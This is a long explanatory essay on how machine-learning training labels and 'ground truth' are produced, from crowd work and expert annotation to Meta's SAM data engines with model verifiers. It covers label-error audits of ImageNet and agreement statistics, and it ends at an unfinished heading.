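# Who makes the labels: people, models and ground truth in machine learning training data

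## What is a training label, and what does "ground truth" mean?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, its most common form, each training example pairs an input, such as an email or a photograph, with a label, the answer the program should give for that input. The program is called the model, and the adjustable numbers inside it are its parameters. Training changes the parameters until the model's answers come close to the labels.

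For a long time, people produced most labels one item at a time. Now a person often checks a label that a model has proposed, and in some projects nobody looks at the individual labels. All three arrangements are in use, sometimes within one dataset, and they differ in who decides the answer. Once a label is in the training set, it affects the model in the same way under each arrangement, as the example of a spam filter shows.

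### How a label enters training

Suppose a filter reads a message that contains the word "prize". It has a weight for every word it knows, adds up the weights of the words in the message, and converts the sum into a probability p that the message is spam. Say p comes out at 0.3. The label y is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail, which filter researchers call "ham". A loss function then turns the distance between prediction and label into a single number. For this kind of filter (logistic regression) the usual loss is

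loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is spam, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and for this loss the step has a simple form:

new weight = old weight − η (p − y) x

Here x is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. With η at 0.1, the weight for "prize" rises by 0.07, so the next message containing that word gets a higher spam score.

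Suppose the person who labelled the message pressed the wrong button, so that y is 0. The message and the prediction are unchanged, but the loss is now 0.36 and the weight for "prize" falls by 0.03. The calculation's only information about the right answer is y, so the model learns to reproduce the label even when it is wrong. One wrong label among thousands of correct ones has little effect. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the model can learn the pattern. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites earlier experiments by Sculley and Cormack in which real users' mistakes damaged filters more than artificial errors did.

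Labels are also used to test the model. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a competition in which a spam filter received messages one at a time, in chronological order, and classified each one. The organisers compared the filter's answer with a label that people had settled beforehand, and only then gave the filter that label to learn from. A wrong label in this set-up harms both the training and the test, and it can harm the test more. Cormack and Kołcz work through a case in which 6% of the labels are wrong and the filter's true error rate is 0.5%. If all the filter's mistakes fall on wrongly labelled messages, they are counted as correct and the measured error rate is 5.5%, but if none do, it is 6.5%. A filter with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured rate between 5% and 7%, so the test could rank it above the better filter. Cormack and Kołcz cite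 studies in which people's error rate at sorting mail was between 3% and 7%, so 6% is realistic.

"Spam" is a class label, a choice from a fixed list. A label for a photograph may instead be an outline drawn around a car or a tumour, and a label for a language model may be a written answer for the model to imitate. A preference label records which of two answers a judge found better, while a score rates a single answer on a scale. A reward model learns from preference labels to score new answers, which is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an output passes, as a unit test does for code.

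### From the ground to the dataset

A label that a project treats as correct is called "ground truth", whatever its form. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries and declassified archives for the phrase's origin and found it in American military intelligence papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. A footnote in one defines it as finding out the actual state of the land surface in support of airborne sensors. He could not establish who used it first. Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, was using the term by 1965, and NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) opens with the importance of ground truth to the agency's survey flights.

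Doubts about the phrase came almost as early. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, defined it as measurements and observations of the materials that a sensor views from a distance. He complained that collection errors sometimes made the "truth" false, and preferred the term "surface observations", which few others adopted.

The step towards machine learning appears in a NASA manual, *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978). The Landsat satellite measured reflected light over the state of Mississippi in cells of 0.45 hectares. Field staff picked out uniform patches of about 16 hectares, roughly 30 cells each, and recorded what grew there. One field agent could document about six patches a day. A computer used the light readings from those patches as its reference and assigned each remaining cell to the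 most likely category. Joyce calls the patches "training sample sites" because they "train" the computer, and the quotation marks around "train" are Joyce's own.

People could learn which trees stood on a site by walking through it, but they also needed a rule for classifying the site. In one of the manual's examples, a stand counts as pine forest if pines make up at least 75% of the crown area, and somebody had to choose that figure before anyone went out. Even in its most literal sense, then, ground truth combined an observation with a decision about categories.

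In machine learning, ground truth no longer has to come from observation. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, note that the term covers the expected output values for training and testing a model, "obtained by any means". Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, spent two years among image-processing researchers and describes how they collect images, have people mark the targets, and store the images and marks together as the "ground truth". The researchers then split this data at random, design the algorithm on one part and measure its performance on the other.

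His best example is a dataset that Liu and colleagues built in 2007 for finding the most eye-catching, or "salient", object in a picture. People disagree about what catches the eye, so for years the problem had no ground truth. Liu's team started with about 130,000 images and kept the 20,840 that, in their own view, had only one such object. Three workers each drew a rectangle on every image. The team kept the images whose three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000, and nine more workers then marked 5,000 of those. Much of the agreement in the finished dataset came from this selection, which had removed the pictures people would have disagreed about.

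### Three things under one name

"Ground truth" can mean a fact about the world, the consensus of qualified judges, or the reference file a project has agreed to use. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

"Ground truth" implies a fact about the world. Woodhouse thinks the term is accurate only for well-defined classes, such as whether a field is wheat, which someone standing in it can tell. For quantities, he prefers measurement theory's term "accepted reference value". In one of his examples, weather stations measured how much sunlight the Greenland ice reflects over at most 346 square metres, while a satellite pixel covered about 214,000. Because the terrain varies across the pixel, the stations overestimated its average reflectivity by up to 10%. The stations' instruments worked well, but they measured a different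 area from the one climate researchers wanted to know about.

A consensus label records what the annotators agreed on, which may not be the correct answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that radiologists who read the same scan disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. How much this matters depends on the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks such as recognising digits, where it is reasonable to assume that all annotators are approximating one answer, from tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where disagreement may come from several coherent readings. For toxicity, a majority vote gives the most popular reading, and there may be no single correct answer for it to match.

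In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the reference file, which holds the labels that a project treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. Högberg and colleagues describe a much-used dataset of mushrooms whose labels come from a field guide. The guide listed some species as of unknown edibility. The dataset's compiler grouped these with the poisonous ones, a sensible precaution for anyone who might eat them, and the file no longer shows which species they were. Researchers have since scored models on "edible" against "poisonous" as if the guide had used only those two categories. In another of their cases, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. After the investigators changed the ground truth by merging the types into five, a new model reached 92%.

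From such cases Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. They are plainly right about files and consensus, and their practical advice to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results follows from that. But the claim goes too far if it means that nothing outside the file can correct the ground truth. Different choices would have produced a different mushroom dataset, but would not have changed which mushrooms are safe to eat.

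Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, finds that "ground truth" sometimes means the best available external check and sometimes means whatever labels people or models assign. Other researchers give up the single standard and treat disagreement between annotators as information worth training on.

For spam, the three meanings quickly diverge. Cormack's *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) observes that definitions of spam are circular and depend on the intentions of the sender and recipient, which are not in the message. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) deals with messages that a reasonable person could call either spam or good, and on which users often disagree. The competition organisers got round this by writing a definition (roughly, unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient) and applying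 it themselves. They labelled the mail carefully, but Cormack and Kołcz still call truth in spam filtering "an abstraction" that can be approximated but never reached.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

When a project cannot inspect the truth directly, it usually measures whether its annotators agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the standard statistic for two annotators, takes that share out:

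kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each decide whether the same 100 messages are spam. Both say yes to 40 messages and no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20. Only the first says yes to ten of these, and only the second says yes to the other ten. Observed agreement is 0.8. Each annotator says yes 50 times, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the messages and both say no to another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

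Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the annotators still split on the same 20 messages but agree on 4 yeses and 76 noes, observed agreement is still 0.8. But each annotator now answers yes only 14 times, so chance agreement rises to about 0.76 and kappa drops to about 0.17. This is one reason to distrust fixed cut-offs. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, describe the traditional scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", and argue for using kappa to locate disagreement instead of as a pass mark. Related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two annotators.

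A high kappa shows that annotators are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. Thomas and colleagues give the example of observers who record a pupil as "engaged" when the pupil raises a hand. These observers will agree nearly perfectly, but they will all miss the quiet pupil who is listening closely.

For 80,476 messages in the spam data, Cormack and Kołcz had two labels from web volunteers as well as the organisers' careful one. The two volunteer labels matched on 90% of messages, a kappa of about 0.79 (a rough figure, since Cohen's statistic assumes two fixed annotators and each set of labels here mixes many people). Yet on 1,467 messages the volunteer labels agreed with each other but not with the organisers' label. If volunteers' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 460 such cases, allowing for their different error rates on spam and on good mail. So the same messages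 tend to mislead different people. Some of the 1,467 may be the organisers' errors, but Cormack and Kołcz think it reasonable to put those at not much more than 0.5% of a corpus, or about 400 messages here. On that assumption, both volunteers were wrong on roughly a thousand messages, at least by the organisers' definition of spam. A third volunteer would probably have made the same mistake fairly often.

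### Annotator, auditor, observer

So far the annotators have been people working from the raw item. A scheme from research on crowd work, in which online platforms pay people for each small task, describes how people's role may change once language models can label too. An annotator produces the label, an auditor checks labels that a model has produced, and an observer stands by while models do both the labelling and the checking. There are also mixed forms between the annotator and observer roles.

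| Form | Who produces the label | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | A person, unaided | No separate check, or other people |
| AI-supported human annotation | A person, with help from a model, such as a shortlist of tags for an image | The same person, while deciding |
| Human annotation with human verification | A person and a model, on the same task | The person, who also audits the model's version |
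| Human-audited AI annotation | A model | A person |
| AI annotation with AI verification | A model | A model, with people at most observing |

The second and fourth forms are easy to confuse in practice. Someone picking from a model's shortlist must choose a label, but an auditor can let the model's choice stand by doing nothing.

The scheme's proponents report no experiment of their own, but they expect most annotation to become automatic, with people moving from original labelling to auditing. They warn that auditing may take more time than its yes-or-no form suggests. They also expect people to remain involved, because models that train on one another's labels could lose variety and reinforce existing biases. When they wrote, they judged crowd workers to be far from the observer's role. That may be true of crowd platforms, but it is less clearly true of training data in general, because,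 as Offenhuber notes, datasets with labels from other models are often too large for anyone to verify in detail.

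## What did labels made by people rest on?

Human annotators usually relied on more than their own judgment of the raw item. They followed manuals, and several of them voted on the same item. They often started from an answer that a machine had generated, long before language models could generate one.

### Experts with a manual

The Penn Treebank is a large collection of American English in which annotators marked the part of speech of every word and, for much of the text, how the words group into phrases. The project ran from 1989 to 1996 and, according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, produced about 7 million words of tagged text. Annotators chose from 36 part-of-speech tags, plus a few for punctuation and symbols, and followed a written guide on which tag to use in difficult cases.

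Many of the rules were conventions, so the correct label could depend on the project. In the Brown Corpus, an earlier collection, the word "one" in the phrase "the one" always has the tag for a number. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who describe the Treebank's first phase, tagged it as a noun because it is the head of the phrase.

The Treebank's annotators did not tag from scratch either. A program called PARTS proposed a tag for every word, and people corrected the result. After the team converted the program's output to the Treebank's tags, 7–9% of the tags were wrong. Marcus and colleagues chose this arrangement after an experiment at the start of the project, in which four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the program's tags on four others.

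| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Difference from a benchmark version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours correcting. Everyone did the hand tagging first, and their training had included fifteen hours of correcting but only six of tagging. Two people who start from the same proposed tags will also agree more often simply because they leave some of the same tags unchanged. That effect doesn't explain the last row, though, because the benchmark came from the Brown Corpus's own tags, which the team had converted and corrected by hand.

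Much of the remaining disagreement in the correcting task came from one text, which was full of a placeholder symbol for chemical and other formulas. The guide had no rule for the symbol, so the annotators made different choices. The project had not yet decided which tag was right, so more training in linguistics would not have helped them. In other cases there was a rule but the sentence was still ambiguous, for instance about whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun. Marcus and colleagues let annotators record both tags in such cases, so nobody had to make an arbitrary choice.

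### Paid crowds

Expert annotation is slow and expensive. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested an alternative, Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk, on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They bought ten labels for each item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82.

In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for emotions such as anger, fear and joy. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.60 between one expert and the others. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.61, which led to the paper's best-known result, that about four non-experts match one expert.

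The number of workers needed to match one expert varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, but even ten fell slightly short for fear. One expert is also a modest standard, since the experts agreed poorly about some emotions (0.46 for surprise). Averaging several people's labels helps because their individual quirks cancel out, while a lone expert's quirks remain. Snow and colleagues suggest that this is why, for five of the seven ratings, a simple model trained on one worker's label per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's labels. Each set of crowd labels came from several workers, so no one person's quirks affected the whole set.

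Averaging crowd workers' labels cannot add knowledge that none of the workers has. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which one expert label was better than the average of ten crowd labels for fine-grained categories, such as closely related species.

### How ImageNet got its labels

The most influential crowd-labelled dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into thousands of categories. Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. They searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines, which the project's poster, ImageNet (2009), lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. To get more results, they added words from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries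 into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned over 10,000 different images per category on average, but typically only about one web search result in ten showed the right thing.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the search results. Each worker saw the definition of a category, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and picked out the images that contained the object. Although ImageNet is the standard example of human labelling, its workers accepted or rejected labels, such as "whippet", that a search engine had already supplied.

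Workers were asked to find the object named in a search query, not to say what was in the picture. If a search for "computer mouse" returned a photograph of a cluttered desk, the worker only had to find a mouse. Volkov and colleagues write that the search query, rather than any property of the image, typically determined which of several possible labels an image received.

Workers disagreed most about narrow categories. Deng and colleagues show pictures of cats on which six workers disagreed about whether the cat was Burmese. For each category, the team therefore had at least ten people vote on an initial sample of images, and used the votes to estimate how far to trust a given split of votes. Two votes for and one against meant an 85% chance that the image showed a cat, but only a 68% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining image until confidence in the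 result passed a set threshold.

A separate group of people checked a sample of the finished categories and judged 99.7% of the images correct. Like the first workers, they judged only whether the object was somewhere in the image, so many of the images they counted as correct could also show something else.

### Combining several answers into one label

Most projects that collect several answers per item take a majority vote, which gives every annotator the same weight. If some annotators are more reliable than others and their error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives a better answer. It starts from the odds that the true label is "yes" before anyone has voted, and multiplies them by one factor per annotator:

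odds of yes = prior odds × product of [P(answer if truth is yes) / P(answer if truth is no)]

Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time labels an item yes, and two who are right 60% of the time label it no. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the prior odds of yes are 1. The first annotator's yes multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each no multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. The resulting odds are 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so the item is a yes with probability 80%, even though the majority said no. If only one item in ten is a yes, the prior odds are 1/9 and the same three votes give a probability of about 31%.

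Annotators can also err more in one direction than the other. If an annotator marks 95% of spam as spam, but also 60% of good mail, their "spam" label multiplies the odds that a message is spam by only about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60). Their "good" label reduces those odds to an eighth of what they were (0.05 / 0.40).

Snow and colleagues estimated the error rates from items with known expert labels, and the weighted votes were more accurate than plain majority votes by 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. But projects often have no such items. Dawid and Skene solved this problem for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In these records, several observers note the same fact about a patient, and the true answer is not available.

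Their method estimates the true labels and the error rates together. It can start from the raw votes, counting an item with two yeses out of three as two-thirds of a yes. From these initial labels it computes how often each annotator gives each answer for each true class, and how common each class is. It puts those rates into the formula above to get new probabilities for the items, recomputes the rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. An annotator who usually agrees with other reliable annotators gains weight, and one who answers at random ends up with almost none.

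With little data, the method tends to estimate that some annotators never make a certain mistake, which is hard to believe. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reduce this problem by starting each annotator with the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings for each class, 60% of them correct.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. The volunteers who labelled spam did not, since the same messages misled different people. When most annotators share a misconception, the model outputs their answer as the true label and underestimates the accuracy of the few who got it right. Pullin and colleagues themselves say that the method estimates the true class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

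### What people found when they checked again

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test collections of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to flag items whose labels looked doubtful. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where only a random sample of the flagged items was examined. Each worker saw the official label and the model's alternative, and could choose either, both or neither. The official label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers thought it applied.

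By this test, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of some 50 million sketches. These are minimum figures because workers checked only the items that the model had flagged. The workers found no error in about half of those items, so the model's flags alone would have been an unreliable guide to which labels were wrong.

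For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of its 1,000-category version, which researchers commonly treat as a test set. The workers found 2,916 errors, or 5.8%. A panel of more careful reviewers then checked 1,934 images, some flagged by the model and some not, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. The reviewers found fault with 16% of the labels the model had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ImageNet's total error rate was closer to 20%.

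That 20% includes two different problems. If the reviewers' proportions hold for the whole set, the official label is wrong for roughly 9% of all images, and for roughly another 10% it is right but a second label fits equally well.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set, giving an image more than one where appropriate. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the image's new labels, and estimated that the new labels removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They also found that the best recent models' answers matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels still tended to come with gains on the new ones, but less consistently than before.

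In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published the most thorough audit so far. They trained seven annotators in-house, rather than using a crowd, and had them draw a box around every relevant object in all 50,000 images. The annotators studied the images in each category, rewrote its definition where necessary, and then worked through related categories together. Software suggested boxes and labels, which they could ignore. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had several valid labels.

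The difference between 12% and the 9% from Northcutt's reviewers is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the earlier 20% also counted incomplete labels as errors. The share of images with several valid labels changed more, from 14.9% in the labels of Beyer and colleagues to 33.3% in the new labels for the same photographs. Volkov and colleagues attribute the increase to their instructions, which originally asked annotators to mark every object they could find.

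When Northcutt and colleagues removed these errors from the full ImageNet set, the ranking of 34 models barely changed. On the mislabelled images with a clear replacement label, however, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that large models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. Some of the reversal may also be an artefact of how the images were selected. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious images, and an image entered this subset only if workers preferred that model's prediction to the official label, so similar models such as ResNet-18 could be expected to do well on it.

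Volkov's audit offers better evidence for the same suspicion. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% against the old labels and 77.6% against the corrected ones. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3% and 91.4%. One would expect so small a gain if EVA-02 had learned the quirks of ImageNet's labeling as well as how to recognize the objects.

### Is disagreement noise?

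Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method both end with one label per item and treat dissenting votes as mistakes. This is clearly right for some tasks. Snow and colleagues asked workers whether "president" in a given passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority of ten workers matched the expert label in 176 of 177 passages. In the exception, a sentence about the Egyptian president, the expert label was "head of a company". Nine of the ten workers correctly rejected that label, and the tenth made a mistake rather than offering a different perspective worth preserving.

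In other tasks disagreement is worth keeping, as Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, Valerio Basile, and Barbara Plank have all argued. For subjective tasks, Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025) follows Plank in proposing to model what the disagreement means.

Annotators' uncertainty or disagreement sometimes reveals something about the item they are labeling. The Treebank's double tags mark words whose part of speech is left open by the grammar of the sentence. Deng and colleagues noticed that the spread of votes in ImageNet measured how difficult a category was, and they used it to decide how many more votes to buy, but an image's final label does not record that spread.

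Disagreement between annotators can also reveal something about the annotators themselves. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority may rate as harmless. A majority vote would then label them harmless. The Dawid–Skene method could make matters worse, because if gay annotators regularly differ from the majority on such tweets, it will estimate that they are less accurate and give their labels less weight.

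A single label makes a vote of six to four look the same as a vote of ten to nothing. Under the spam filter's training rule from earlier, y = 1 keeps pushing the model's prediction towards certainty, while y = 0.6 pulls it only as far as 0.6, so the model can learn that people are divided. Even then, the training data doesn't show who the four dissenters were or whether they had anything in common.

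Keeping information about disagreement between annotators costs money. Eckman and colleagues note that large projects often collect only about three labels per item, and a vote of two to one could reflect a real difference of opinion or a misclick. An annotator who misclicked will probably correct the label on a second look, while one who reads the item differently should repeat it and label similar items the same way. A project can only tell these cases apart if it pays for repeat labels and records who gave them. Many applications also need a final decision, because a spam filter must either deliver a message or block it. That is a reason to choose a threshold openly when the system goes into use, and the dataset can still keep the individual votes.

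### The question and the people who answer it

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and layout of a question affect the answers, and the same is true of labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that presented an annotation task in five designs. Depending on the design, annotators marked between 52% and 59% of the items as offensive, and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. The models trained on these labels also differed in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

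In related experiments, Beck found that labels changed when the two questions appeared on separate screens instead of together on one. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a text hateful or offensive as the session went on.

Labels also depend on the list of possible answers. Northcutt's reviewers and the Mechanical Turk workers looked at the same flagged ImageNet images. The workers accepted the model's alternative as the correct label for 25% of them, and the reviewers for 18%. The reviewers more often answered that neither label was right. Northcutt and colleagues think the reviewers may have known a better label than the two on the screen. The workers, with five seconds per image, tended to pick one of the two.

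Volkov and colleagues had studied ImageNet's problems for years but could not write adequate instructions in advance. Their annotators asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, and the team added special markers for such cases partway through the work. The team had also told annotators to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and whether they got a label depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team changed the rule to cover only what a person notices on first viewing.

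Labels also depend on who the annotators are. Beck found that an annotator's first language affected hate-speech labels. Eckman and colleagues report that crowd workers tend to be younger, better educated and poorer than the general population. The members of Volkov's team all had European backgrounds and had to look up some of the objects they were labelling, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. A project can also no longer be sure that an online worker isn't passing the items to a language model.

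One ImageNet photograph shows a desk, and its original label is "computer mouse". Volkov's annotators also marked a keyboard, its space bar, the desk, a mobile phone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. All these labels are correct. ImageNet's crowd workers had to say whether the picture contained a particular object, while Volkov's annotators had to say what they noticed in it. A human label shows how particular people judged an item under particular instructions.

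## How did one series of image datasets pass from people to models?

Outlining an object takes much longer than naming it. The outline, or mask, marks which pixels of a picture belong to the object. For COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday photographs, people needed about a minute and a half per mask. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta published three models that draw masks, along with the datasets it had built to train them. Models did more of the labeling as the series went on, but the change wasn't steady. People had stopped looking at individual masks by the end of the first project, but they checked masks again in the second.

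### The first dataset: from clicking to a grid of points

The Segment Anything Model, or SAM, takes a picture and a prompt, such as a click on an object, and returns a mask. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) describe building the model and its dataset together. Annotators used SAM to draw masks, the team retrained SAM on those masks, and the improved model helped annotators draw the next ones faster.

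| Stage | What people did | New masks | Human time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | Clicked on objects and touched up SAM's outlines | 4.3 million | 34 seconds at first, 14 by the end |
| Semi-automatic | Outlined whatever the model had left | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Fully automatic | Nothing | 1.1 billion | None |

The time per mask went back up in the second stage because a detector had already filled in the obvious objects, and the small or inconspicuous ones left for the annotators were harder to label.

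In the last stage, a program laid a grid of 32 by 32 points over each of 11 million photographs and gave SAM each point as a click. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returned several masks per point, typically a whole object, a part and a smaller part. The program kept a mask if SAM's estimate of its quality was high and its outline was stable. SAM gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, and an outline is stable if it hardly changes when the cut-off moves slightly above or below 0.5. After the program removed duplicates, about 100 masks per photograph remained.

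These masks come without names for the objects they outline. The team suggested that annotators outline things they could describe, but did not record the descriptions, so a mask was correct if it followed the edge of some object or part. Annotators therefore did not have to settle what to call the thing in the picture, the question that had caused most of ImageNet's problems.

The fully automatic masks made up 99.1% of the total, so Mintun and colleagues checked their quality. They had professional annotators improve every mask in 500 randomly chosen pictures, about 50,000 masks, and compared each mask before and after using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. The IoU was above 0.9 for 94% of the masks. Earlier studies had estimated the consistency between two human annotators at 0.85 to 0.91 IoU.

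That comparison favors the model because the professionals started from SAM's masks, so every mask they left unchanged counted as a perfect match, whereas the earlier figures compare different people's annotations. The training results are better evidence. Averaged over 23 other datasets, a model trained only on the automatic masks scored about half a point of IoU (on a scale of 100) below one trained on masks from all three stages. People also rated SAM's masks above those of ViTDet, a detector trained on COCO and a second dataset, even though ViTDet's masks matched those datasets' labels better. Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet had learned the quirks of the labels, much as some image classifiers seem to have learned ImageNet's.

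The published dataset contains only the automatic masks, which SAM generated after training on the 10.2 million masks from the first two stages.

### Video brings people back as auditors

For video, the label is a "masklet", a mask that follows one object from frame to frame. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) first had annotators use the original SAM to draw the mask on every frame, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. Once a new model could carry a mask forward through the video, annotators only had to correct it where it drifted, and the time fell to 7.4 seconds. With the finished SAM 2, it fell to 4.5 seconds.

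SAM 2 also produced masklets without any human prompt. Unlike the automatic masks of 2023, these went to a separate group of annotators, who marked each one satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Only the satisfactory ones entered the dataset directly. They account for 451,700 of the 642,600 masklets in the published set, so a model made most of the labels and people checked them.

The faster method's masks mostly matched those from the slow, frame-by-frame method, but less often for small objects. Ravi and colleagues found that all of the large masks had an IoU above 0.75 with the frame-by-frame version, compared with 72.8% of the small ones. Some of that difference is expected, because a few pixels affect IoU more on a small object. The team used the slow method for the validation and test videos so that SAM 2's biases would not affect the labels used to evaluate it.

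### SAM 3: labels with names again

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. A label can now go wrong in more ways. The mask may be sloppy, it may be a good outline of the wrong thing, or the picture may contain a second bus that has no mask. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the production of a label for a picture into five steps, which they call a data engine:

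1. A model writes a caption for the picture, and a second program extracts noun phrases from it.
2. Another model, in later rounds SAM 3 itself, draws masks for everything that seems to match a phrase.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it fits the phrase and has a clean outline.
4. A verifier decides whether the accepted masks cover every instance of the phrase.
5. If they don't, a person adds, removes or redraws masks until the set is complete.

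A phrase that passes step 4 goes straight into the dataset. Many of the phrases are meant to describe something that isn't in the image. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, a model might suggest "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and the engine keeps the suggestion if the current version of SAM 3 wrongly draws a mask for it. In the main image dataset, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs have no matching object, so the correct label for those pairs is no mask.

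At first, people did the verification, each specialising in one of the two checks. This phase produced 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then used their accept and reject decisions to train Llama 3.2, Meta's general-purpose language model, to do the same checks. The model receives the picture with the mask marked on it, a shortened version of the guidelines for human annotators, and a multiple-choice question. It learns to choose the answer that a person chose. The corrections from step 5 supplied more examples, since a mask drawn by hand counts as one to accept. The first round of training used over 200 million examples from both checks. A second used around 10 million high-quality human decisions and produced a separate verifier for each check.

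With these verifiers in place, the next phase added 122 million pairs. People mostly worked on the pairs that had failed. Under the scheme from research on crowd work, people would move from making labels to auditing them. Here they audited only briefly before models took over most of that work, leaving people to draw masks by hand where SAM 3 did badly.

Carion and colleagues timed four versions of the process on narrow food and drink terms, such as "kefir", that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on. The figures are seconds of human work per image-phrase pair:

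| Arrangement | Object present | Object absent | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person draws all masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models do both checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving people SAM 3's masks saved hardly any time on its own. Splitting the job into separate checks saved more, and adding model verifiers then roughly doubled throughput. About three quarters of the time the verifiers saved came from image-phrase pairs where the object is absent. To confirm that a photograph contains no kefir, a person must first find out what kefir looks like, and the verifiers nearly eliminated that work.

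In video, model proposals made people slower. Annotators who drew masklets from scratch spent 2,307 seconds on each pair of video and phrase. Those who checked and corrected a model's masklets spent 3,221 seconds but labeled 9% more objects, because the proposals drew their attention to objects that the other group had missed. People verified all of SAM 3's video training data.

### How good were the model verifiers?

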